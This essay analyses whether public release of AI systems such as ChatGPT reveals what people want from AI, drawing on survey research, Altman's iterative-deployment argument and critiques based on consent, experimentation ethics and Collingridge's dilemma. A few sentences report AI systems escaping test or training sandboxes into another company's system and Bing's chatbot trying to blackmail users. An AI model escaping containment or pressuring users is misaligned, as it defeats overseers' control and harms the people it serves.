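# Public deployment as a way of finding out what people want from AI, and its limits

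## Deployment, preferences and the ways of finding out what people want

Public deployment, or release, means making an AI system available to the general public, free or for payment. More or less anyone can then use it, whereas the developer chooses who takes part in a laboratory test or a trial with invited users. The subject gained wide attention in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and does writing tasks in ordinary language. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI's own count, published in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), was 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or roughly one person in seven on Earth.

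Companies release AI systems to earn money, to keep up with rivals and to see what goes wrong in practice. Some also say that release helps people find out what they want from AI. OpenAI, which calls releasing a series of increasingly capable systems "iterative deployment", has argued that a gradual transition lets people collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". On this view, release is a form of preference elicitation, the general term for methods of finding out what people want. Other forms include surveys, elections, markets and records of behaviour. They do not all measure the same thing, and two sound methods can give opposite answers about the same person.

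### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they choose or use. Economists have long known that the two diverge. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual explanation that what people say tends to reflect ideals, intentions and social desirability, while what they do also reflects their circumstances and the trade-offs they face. A considered preference is what people want after balanced information, discussion and time to think.

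Suppose a job applicant uses a chatbot for her covering letters. In a survey, she says that chatbots should criticise applicants' drafts but leave the writing to the applicants. This is her stated preference. On most evenings, tired and with four applications due, she asks for a finished letter, changes two lines and sends it. An analyst with access to her records would infer that she wants finished letters, which is her revealed preference. Then she spends a weekend discussing the matter with other applicants, recruiters and careers advisers. Recruiters tell her that they receive hundreds of similar letters and have stopped reading them. An applicant writing in a second language tells her that the chatbot removed a real handicap. She now wants chatbots to correct language but not write whole letters, provided the rule applies to everyone. Without such a rule, she will keep sending finished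 letters because other applicants will do the same.

Her behaviour and her considered view are consistent. She picked the best option available while everyone else had the same tool, and an analyst could not find the option she would have preferred in her records because nobody had offered it to her. But considered preferences depend on who chose the speakers and the briefing papers, and they can't be found in existing data, so someone has to bring people together and run the exercise.

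*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses a related idea, "deep preferences", which are those that would best satisfy a user's deep values and commitments. A considered preference is the outcome of a procedure, whereas any procedure might fail to identify a deep preference. The paper concludes that where people's deep preferences differ from what they say and do, developers would have to impose constraints that they did not learn from users.

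Stated and revealed preferences seem to diverge by different amounts depending on the task and the question. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two AI agents that made decisions on a person's behalf. One agent received 13 of the person's earlier choices, and the other received instructions the person had written. The first correctly predicted 74% of later choices and the second 71%, a small difference, and as few as two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. The experiment tested the agents against people's later choices rather than what they would have wanted on reflection, so it provides little evidence about considered preferences.

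The connection looks weaker in ratings of chatbot answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first scored how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The ratings tracked features the survey had not mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language, at least as closely as they tracked the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities in the survey. The measures may be partly at fault, because participants who valued a quality did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Written comments were also more informative than the general scores. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight when they rated. Stated preferences can therefore be some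 guide to behaviour, but a specific comment such as "this was too long" is a much better guide than a general one such as "I want accurate answers".

### What the preferences are about

People can have preferences about at least three things. One is how a product behaves, including how long its answers are, how frank it is and what it refuses to do. Another is where AI is used, for instance in hiring, classrooms or hospitals. A third is whether companies should develop more capable AI at all, and how fast.

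OpenAI has drawn a line close to the one between the first two. It wants society to agree on extremely wide bounds for how AI can be used, and individual users to have a lot of discretion within them. Some such line makes sense because the choices affect different people. When the job applicant changes her chatbot's settings or switches to another chatbot, she mostly affects herself. But she cannot opt out when an employer uses AI to sort applications, whatever product she prefers at home. Nor does any product let her choose the pace of AI development. She could cancel her subscription in protest, but the company could not tell from the cancellation alone whether she objected to the pace or the price.

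Evidence about one of these objects is therefore not necessarily evidence about another, and survey data support this. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on society (48%). In every age group, between 61% and 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly. Since 66% of under-30s use chatbots and at least 61% think AI is advancing too quickly, both must be true of at least 27% of them.

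Someone who finds a chatbot useful has learned something about the chatbot, but can consistently think that the industry should slow down, or that the tool has no place in a primary school. Similarly, plenty of commuters drive to work every day and vote for better trains. We also can't infer how a person thinks a chatbot should answer a medical question from their wish for slower development.

### Three routes from a release to a lesson

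A release could inform someone about public preferences by three routes, and they lead to different recipients.

People try the system and form opinions, but others learn of these only if users voice them to a pollster, at an election or in a letter to a legislator. This is the signal that voters and governments receive, though companies can read the same polls. It is also the only route that can carry a view about all three objects, since people cannot express an opinion on the pace of development by clicking. Its weakness is that an evening with a chatbot gives first-hand knowledge of its answers and some of its mistakes, but almost none of its effect on hiring or of what a company plans to build next. People also form opinions about AI before they use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about one in ten Americans think first of robots and science fiction when they think of AI, which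 gives some support to the idea that experience could correct such impressions.

Use also leaves records of who uses a product, how often and for what, and these go to the company. Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated pipeline designed to protect privacy. Governments and researchers without such access depend on what the company publishes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same title as Chatterji and colleagues' paper, notes that outsiders know what people do with the chatbot almost entirely through the operator's aggregate reports. Researchers can instead ask users to donate their conversations, but then they learn about the people who agree, and the study limits its estimates to its own participants' population.

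Usage records also give more weight to people who use AI heavily. A poll or an election counts each person once, while a tally of conversations counts the heaviest users hundreds of times. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that most users rarely or never show most of the signs of emotional engagement it looked for, and that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of those signs.

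The remaining route is user feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons between answers, and complaints. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes this explicit feedback from implicit feedback, which developers infer from behaviour. With a music service, marking a song as a favourite is explicit feedback, while playing it every morning is implicit. Explicit feedback also goes to the company and can change the product directly, because developers train models to give more of the answers that people rate highly. But its scope is narrow, because pressing "thumbs down" lets a user reject an answer but not object to the use of AI in job interviews.

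In September 2026, OpenAI released Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month, and in December it extended them to the $20 tier. Dots are AI agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases for a user. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's account that it worked with the first group to make the agents more reliable and capable. OpenAI also staggered the release because the agents needed a lot of computing power, and it had to make them cheaper to run before it could offer them more widely. Still, the lessons came from a particular group of people, whom the company described as "really eager early adopters".

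### Selection effects and random assignment

People who pay $100 a month for a new kind of agent probably liked the idea before they tried it. If a survey then found them more enthusiastic than everyone else, we couldn't conclude that using the agent made them so. This is a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before use.

Selection alone can make users of AI view it more favourably than non-users do. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male, though the gap later narrowed dramatically, and in the United States men tend to view AI more favourably than women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 100 men and 100 women, that 40% of the men and 20% of the women favour AI, and that trying it changes nobody's mind. If 60 men and 20 women become users, 28 of the 80 users favour AI, or 35%, compared with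 32 of the 120 non-users, or 27%. A newspaper could truthfully report that users are eight points more favourable, and a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that using AI makes people like it more.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Young Americans use chatbots most and are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, so simply comparing users with non-users could hide any favourable effect of use.

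Researchers can partly correct for differences between users and non-users by comparing people of the same age, sex and education. But this accounts only for the differences they measured, and others, such as curiosity or trust in technology, may matter more. They can also survey the same people before and after they start using AI, which helps with fixed differences between people. But people who start in a given year may do so because of something, such as a new job, that would have changed their opinions anyway.

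Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide which participants receive access to a system, or encouragement to use it. The two groups are then alike on average before the experiment, even in ways nobody measured. If their opinions differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the access or encouragement caused the difference. Some participants will ignore the tool they receive, and some in the other group will find one for themselves, so the comparison usually shows the effect of offering the tool and understates the effect of using it. Experiments that assign access to individuals also cannot show how those people would feel about AI after their employers, schools and competitors had all reorganised around it.

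Random assignment, which lets an experiment show cause and effect, is easy to confuse with random sampling. In random sampling, chance decides whom a researcher questions, so that a survey can represent a whole population. An experiment on volunteers may establish that use changed their minds, but not whether it would change anyone else's. Researchers with a perfectly representative poll can still conclude that use changed people's views when people who already held those views were more likely to become users.

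### Where the positions part

Defenders of release as a way of learning argue that people can form informed views only about technology they have used. Some critics reply that release commits society to a technology before society has chosen it, because people and institutions adapt to it and doing without it becomes harder. Others reply that people do not need to use the technology first, because a random sample of the public could say what people want if given balanced information and time.

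Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions. One is whether using AI changes what people think of it, or whether users differed from non-users to begin with. If use doesn't change opinion, the case for release loses an important premise, although companies would still learn how to improve their products. If it does, another question is whether the public's views shifted accordingly as AI spread beyond its first enthusiasts.

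Other questions concern the records. Non-users leave none and heavy users leave the most, so whose preferences do the records contain? Does frequent use show that people want a thing, or might they, like the job applicant, use it because everyone else does?

There are different ways to ask an informed sample what it wants. Deliberative polls survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, while citizens' assemblies have people chosen by lot write joint recommendations. These methods should also be judged by whether the wider public would recognise the participants' views as its own, whether participants can judge a technology that many of them have barely used, and whether anyone with the power to act on their advice does so.

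## The case that people must use AI before they can judge it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. In The New York Times' *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), one of the hosts said that a description of ChatGPT would have sounded "pretty cool" five years earlier, but that it was hard to know what it was before using it. Altman answered that explaining it in advance "wouldn't have made that much of a difference", and that OpenAI had tried. He said that people are busy and don't have time to listen to technologists speculate about things that may never happen, but that a product they get real value from is different.

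The host and Altman gave different reasons. The host thought descriptions fail to convey what AI is like, while Altman thought people don't have time for them. If the host is right, people must use AI before they can judge it, but if they only lack time, then setting some aside for a good briefing could also work.

Altman has made the point in other ways too. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", an essay that OpenAI published in early 2023, he wrote that a gradual transition lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that the company had put early versions into the world "so that people can form intuitions". Together with what he has said about institutions and timing, this gives an argument with five premises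 and a conclusion:

1. Most people learn little about AI from descriptions of it.
2. They learn a good deal by using it.
3. Institutions such as schools and legislatures need time to understand AI, write rules for it and change how they work.
4. Early systems are weak enough that mistakes with them do limited harm, and people can correct them.
5. If developers kept AI to themselves until it was very powerful, people and institutions would have to do all their learning at once, with far more at stake.
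6. Developers should therefore release AI early and in small steps.

Altman usually compares public deployment with secrecy. He told the *Hard Fork* hosts that some people in the field used to want a small group to build AGI in private and then "push a button all at once". In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), he said that OpenAI could have worked in its own building for five more years and produced something "jaw-dropping", but that the public could not have prepared for the shock. The argument for public deployment is strong against secrecy, because people can't form a view of a system they have never heard of, but it is weaker against the options in between, such as public demonstrations, long trials with invited users, or fewer releases.

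Altman's best example comes from schools. He said that school districts rushed to ban ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but that within months districts and teachers were calling the bans a mistake and encouraging pupils to get good at using it. He argued that this could not have happened without the release. The example is useful because it concerns where AI should be used, which a company cannot learn from ratings of a chatbot's answers. A district that lifts its ban because its teachers have come to value the tool has learned what it wants, but a district might also give up on a ban because every pupil has the tool on a phone and the ban can't be enforced. Altman doesn't say how many districts lifted their bans for each reason.

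### From a withheld model to iterative deployment

OpenAI came to this position from nearly the opposite one. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, or program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write passages of its own. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company held back the full model and published a much smaller one because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and produce spam. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could assess each version, discuss what it meant for society and see what followed before the next came out. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

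The general public had little part in this. Running GPT-2 took some technical skill, and most of the lessons came from researchers. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported that partners at Cornell University had asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. These findings were all about risk, and even the people in the Cornell survey judged only whether the text was believable, not whether they wanted such systems.

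"Planning for AGI and beyond" gave the public a much larger role. Altman wrote that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far" and that this made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. If experts cannot foresee how people will use AI, they are unlikely to know in advance what people will want from it.

OpenAI tried to fit a release to what the public could absorb. Altman told *Hard Fork* that the company first planned to launch its chat interface in March 2023 together with a new model, GPT-4. It decided that releasing both at once would be too much for society to take in, so it released the interface earlier with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. A year later, he still thought this was a good decision. But the weaker model turned out to be powerful enough for many uses, and he wished that OpenAI had released something in between first, though he doubted that it would have helped. Even a company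 that wants to release AI gradually cannot easily predict how big a change each release will be.

OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its mind after GPT-2. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. On that view, it could only practise beforehand, so it treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's power seemed to warrant. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers and society learning something from each one about the next. In April 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He also restated the argument that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time.

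The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks the caution over GPT-2 looks silly only because the model turned out to have little effect on the world, which nobody could have known in 2019. He thinks the point of iterative deployment is to test whether a system is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. He supports it for present systems, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

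Altman wrote in *Ten years* that the strategy had been controversial but had since "become the industry standard". Other companies do release their models in series, but not all of them conclude from society's need for time that they should release early. In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development so that social institutions and safety research could keep up. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼宣布OpenAI进入第三发展阶段* (2026) reported this alongside a new plan from Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, who also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary. So both companies accept that institutions need time, and by 2026 both had said that gradual product releases might not give them enough.

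### Public understanding, safety testing and shared benefits

OpenAI usually gives several reasons for iterative deployment at once. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists a better understanding of safety and misuse, time for society to adapt, and putting AI's benefits into people's hands. One of these reasons can hold without the others, and evidence for one gives little support to the rest.

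At the DealBook conference in November 2026, Altman defended iterative deployment by saying that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news report *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026). That may be true, but it is a claim about finding faults, and a few hundred expert testers might find a fault that millions of satisfied users never notice. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that the incident Altman has described as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call happened during an evaluation, when an AI system escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and got into another company's system.

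The claim that deployment benefits people is also separate from the claim that it reveals what they want. A free bus service helps its passengers even if the council never learns which routes they want. Similarly, ChatGPT could save a billion people time each week without anyone learning more about what they want from AI.

Adapting to AI is easy to confuse with understanding what one wants from it. A university that moves its essays back into the examination hall has adapted to chatbots, but that doesn't mean it has decided it is glad to have them. When Altman says that society and technology must "co-evolve", he seems to mean both that people will adjust and that they will work out what they want. Only the second is relevant to whether releasing AI is a good way to find out what people want from it.

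### What the argument assumes

Experience with one system helps people judge the next only if the two are reasonably alike, so the argument depends on gradual progress. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots invent references has learned little about an agent that can spend their money. Mowshowitz disputes that progress has been smooth so far. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible jumps, and expects the most important ones to come later. Altman himself wrote in "Planning for AGI and beyond" that the transition might begin slowly but that he expected its last stages to be fast. If he is right, the public would have the least time to practise just before the most important systems arrive. Living through several releases might still teach people that AI improves quickly, but not what the next system will be like.

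The argument also holds only if mistakes can be reversed, since otherwise the stakes are not low while people learn. This depends partly on how a developer releases a model. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. For this reason, Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly be far more aggressive when they keep the weights. Even then, they may lose control of when the weights become public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the launch. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the changes that schools and employers have made around it, and critics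 of release begin with this problem.

Finally, the public has to use systems close to the most capable ones that exist. OpenAI has always allowed for exceptions to this. The 2023 essay says that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if a model's risks were unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in secure settings, run it only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

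These are sensible precautions, but each of them takes away the first-hand experience on which the argument depends. If an AI designs a drug and the company releases only the drug, patients learn about the drug but not about the AI. The exceptions would also apply to the most dangerous systems, about which the public has the strongest claim to an informed opinion. In September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI must be willing to pause or withhold its most powerful systems until it could make a convincing safety case. OpenAI already had an unreleased system that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

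Even people who use a leading model may see little of what makes it important. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that same month, reported that its new model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it. Someone who asks Astra to plan a holiday will learn how well it plans holidays, but she will have to read about its ability to break into computer networks. She then relies on a description, which is what the argument for public deployment says people cannot judge AI by.

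### Whether ChatGPT woke the public

A related argument is that even if people learned little from ChatGPT about how AI would affect them, its release may have made the public and governments take AI seriously. Altman has said so several times. In *Ten years*, he wrote that "the world took notice", and took much more notice after GPT-4. He told *Hard Fork* that the world had to take notice at some point, that sooner was better than later, and that only a consumer product could have made this happen. The Atlantic called ChatGPT "a way of serving notice".

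Some people who worry about dangerous AI make their own version of this case. Scott Alexander described it in early 2023 in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, calling it the fire alarm argument. It was one of three arguments he had heard in debates and suspected OpenAI might be relying on. According to this argument, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to blackmail its users and people had laughed it off, but at some point a stronger system would do something frightening enough that governments and scientists would respond together. It would be better for this to happen five years before AI could build superweapons than five months before, and moving faster now might lengthen that interval. Alexander was sceptical, partly because a government might ignore the warning or make matters worse.

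Mowshowitz disagrees with Altman about the main effect of ChatGPT's release. He describes it as a "starting gun" that massively increased use of AI, interest in it and spending on it, while bringing OpenAI capital and helping turn it into a product company. He leaves open whether the overall effect was good. Both accounts can be true, since the same release can get the attention of voters and investors. But the argument for release was that it would give people time. If investors reacted first and funded faster development, the public may have started learning about AI earlier and still had less time to finish.

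The events of 2026 support part of the fire alarm argument. OpenAI paused some training runs to strengthen its safeguards, and in September, after an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That month Altman also supported "pacing" AI development so that the most advanced models would not advance faster than people's ability to control them (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). A frightening incident can evidently change what a company does. But neither escape required a product launch, and most people could learn of them only from the news, so they support disclosing accidents promptly more than releasing products early.

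People can also be aware of AI without understanding it. In August 2026, Gizmodo quoted Altman as admitting that the field had not "done a very good job of explaining to people what the benefits are" or how it could reduce the downsides. This seems inconsistent with what he said in 2023. By August 2026, ChatGPT had been public for more than three and a half years, and if using it taught people what they needed to know, the explanations should have mattered less. Perhaps using a chatbot shows people what it can do for them, but someone still has to tell them what AI may do to everyone else.

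### Alexander's objection about pace

Alexander also considered what would follow if OpenAI's premises were true. He wrote that a company that wanted society to learn gradually would release one system, then wait to release the next until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought that society had even partly adapted to any of them. OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do all its research in secret and release the results at once. Alexander thought many plans were better than either doing that or going at full speed.

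OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 supports his view. The company took nine months to release the model in four sizes, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Altman has voiced a similar worry. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that people needed time "to adapt, to give input", and that "you could imagine us getting that wrong".

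Alexander offered some replies on OpenAI's behalf. In one, responsible developers are, say, two years ahead of irresponsible ones. They can use up this lead only once, by slowing down, and safety researchers would learn more from two extra years with advanced systems than with today's, so the responsible developers should hurry now and slow down later. Another reply is that if researchers find the efficient methods early, further progress will depend on building ever larger and more expensive computers, which takes time and is hard to hide. Otherwise, a future AI might find those methods and improve very suddenly.

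Alexander doubted both. Rivals had caught up with OpenAI's language models within months, so the lead hardly existed, and the safety researchers he spoke to were already busy with existing systems. In any case, the race reply is about when researchers should have their extra time. It doesn't show that the public can learn enough when a new system arrives every few months. The computing reply is more relevant because, if it is right, the later steps would be smaller, but the public would be hurrying now in exchange for time it might never get.

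A better reply is that OpenAI controls its own releases but not the progress of the whole field. Suppose that the best systems improve by 12 points a year on some scale, whatever OpenAI does. One release a year would expose the public to a 12-point jump, while four evenly spaced releases would reduce each jump to three points, so waiting longer between releases would make each jump bigger. Altman made a similar argument in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), saying that more capable models would need smaller, more frequent updates and closer monitoring of how people used them.

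The reply fails if releases speed up the field. If excitement over each launch attracts enough money and competitors to raise progress to 24 points a year, four releases mean jumps of six points, and the public has twice as much to take in in the same year. Alexander believed something like this was happening. He noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he thought they had overreacted. The forecasts don't show how much of that shift was due to ChatGPT's release and how much to the research behind it. But Mowshowitz's point about spending makes it hard to believe the release had no effect, so OpenAI's reply works only to the extent that rivals would have moved nearly as fast without ChatGPT.

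Altman has since supplied another possible reply. In an August 2026 interview, published in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly and had been wrong about the speed. People kept buying from the same companies and working in familiar ways. He was rather glad, because this made the transition slower and smoother. If he is right, fast releases do less harm to gradual adjustment than Alexander feared. But slow change also delays what people can learn from using AI. If most employers have barely changed how they work, their staff have not yet experienced what AI will do to their jobs, even if they have tried many models.

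By late 2026 OpenAI had accepted part of Alexander's conclusion, though mostly for safety reasons. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They also wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. A developer could show that it had enough safeguards and that people could still monitor its models while the public was still making up its mind about the previous system.

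## The case that release commits society before it has chosen

Critics of early release object that by the time the public decides what it wants from AI, it may have few choices left. By then, they argue, schools will have rewritten their courses around chatbots and employers will have cut the staff who used to do the work, without anyone asking people whether they wanted this. Some critics object mainly to the lack of consent, while others worry more that these changes will be hard to reverse. Critics also complain that people are forming their opinions using weaker systems than the ones that matter most.

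### An experiment without consent

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected on grounds of consent in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill in 2023. Altman had just told a conference of software developers that people should start using AI agents early to get a sense of how life would change as the agents improved. Mizrahi argued that nobody would take a drug company seriously if it said this about a drug with known safety problems. Drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who give informed consent, and can sell them only once trials show they are safe and effective. Mizrahi wants the same rule for AI.

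Like volunteers in a drug trial, ChatGPT's users chose to sign up. But a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, while a chatbot also affects people who may never have opened an account, such as the teacher who has to mark essays written with it and the illustrator who loses commissions. Even the users agreed only to terms of service, and they could not knowingly accept effects that nobody had yet discovered.

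If people can't judge AI until they have used it, as Altman argues, they can't give informed consent to its release. But critics who insist on informed consent before release have to explain how people would get the information they need.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) proposes a solution in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and he thinks introducing one amounts to a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it that. But he rejects individual informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. It may be impossible to find everyone a technology will affect, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. The information people would need to give informed consent may not exist either.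 In medicine, by contrast, the risks usually fall on the individual patient, and doctors at least know the possible effects.

Van de Poel instead adapted three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into 16 conditions for technology. He wrote before chatbots were common, but his conditions fit them well. The table applies each condition to the public release of a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, such as ChatGPT.

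| Van de Poel's condition | How a public chatbot release compares |
|---|---|
| 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Partly met. Trials with volunteers can find many faults, but not what happens when every pupil in a country has the tool. |
| 2. Someone monitors the risks and protects privacy | Partly met. The company can study conversations, but they don't show what happens to other people. |
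| 3. The experimenter can and will change or stop the experiment | The company can change or withdraw the model. It may be unwilling, because stopping costs revenue. |
| 4. The experimenter contains risks as far as is reasonable | Partly met. Filters block some harmful answers, but users can take the rest anywhere. |
| 5. The experiment grows in deliberate steps | The models may improve in steps, but the audience can grow all at once. |
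| 6. The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in | Doubtful, for the reasons Collingridge gave (below). |
| 7. The experiment does not undermine resilience | Depends on whether people keep the skills to manage without it. |
| 8. Social benefits are reasonable to expect | Met. |
| 9. Responsibilities are clear | The company answers for its product, but nobody in particular answers for the effects on schools or jobs. |
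| 10. The subjects know about the experiment | Users know that they are using AI. Other people may not know that AI wrote the letter they are reading. |
| 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Not met by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on its own decision. |
| 12. The subjects can influence it | Users can send ratings and complaints. Non-users have to go through politics or the press. |
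| 13. The subjects can withdraw | Users can close their accounts. Non-users have nothing to close. |
| 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly | Depends on age checks and safeguards, which are hard to enforce when almost anyone can sign up. |
| 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Disputed. The people who gain time and those who lose work are often different people. |
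| 16. Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | A user can correct a bad answer. A worker who loses customers to AI usually gets nothing from its developer. |

Van de Poel warns against treating the conditions as a checklist and adding up passes and failures, because each condition is an obligation that stronger reasons can override. Still, a chatbot release clearly meets the conditions better for its users than for everyone else. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* extends his framework to AI at work, where even users may have little choice, since an employee might have to resign to withdraw.

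The condition about growing in steps is the most awkward for OpenAI, which defends its releases as gradual. Van de Poel took this condition from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social experiments limited to part of society. OpenAI increases its models' capabilities in steps, but the number of people exposed to them can still jump. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*. To follow Popper's idea more closely, OpenAI might have given the chatbot to 20 towns for a year and compared them with 20 others. Assigning the towns at random would also have shown how access affects people's opinions.

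United Nations University calls the release "one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in human history" and says nobody can now roll it back. Under the stricter definition in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, an experiment needs close monitoring and someone who can stop it. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off in November 2022, but its users could now go to another company's chatbot or download a model with public weights, so no single developer can end the experiment.

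The lack of democratic approval is harder to assess. Nobody voted on smartphones either, and a legislature that had to approve every new product would block many that people would come to like. Van de Poel asks for approval only of experimental technologies, but he admits that the boundary is unclear. So the disagreement is partly over whether ChatGPT in 2022 was more like a new phone or a new drug. ChatGPT's effects on non-users make it less like either, and those effects are the best argument for some kind of collective decision.

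### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of going back. While people can still control a technology, they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains his example of the car. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, change had become difficult.

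A technology becomes entrenched when other things come to depend on it, because changing it then means changing them too. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds this kind of entrenchment in AI's physical infrastructure and supply chains, and in institutions and habits of thought. Rapid adoption may make the problem worse. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

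Suppose a town council adds a chatbot to its enquiry desk. At first it keeps all ten staff, so if residents dislike the chatbot, the council can switch it off the same afternoon. Each year the chatbot gets a little better, and two people leave and aren't replaced. After five years the desk has no staff left. The residents now know what they think of the chatbot, but the council never voted on closing the desk, and to reopen it, the council would have to hire and train ten people.

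Gradual release answers the first half of the dilemma, because people learn about the effects step by step instead of having to predict them. Van de Poel recommends gradual introduction for this reason, and Collingridge himself favoured trial and error. But it may worsen the second half, because when every step is small and useful, no step seems to require a decision, and people come to depend on the technology while they are still learning about it.

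Collingridge also set conditions for trial and error that OpenAI's version mostly fails to meet. He thought a decision was easy to correct if people could discover a mistake and undo its costs, both quickly and at little expense. A chatbot's tone meets this standard because the company can change it in days, but the data centres behind it don't, because they have several of the features that he thought made a technology inflexible, including large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also wanted to keep several technical options open, and according to Genus and Stirling, he worried that competition closes them because rivals all try to perfect the same design. Finally, he thought trial and error required the affected groups to share power, "each having a veto". ChatGPT's users can complain or leave, but no one outside the company has a veto.

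He also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners expected demand to grow and built more power stations just in case. Consumers adjusted to the extra supply by using more electricity, so the forecast came true. The same could happen with AI if companies build computing capacity for the demand they expect and then put AI into products that people already use. Usage would rise partly because of the companies' own investment, so the rise would not by itself prove that the public wanted AI.

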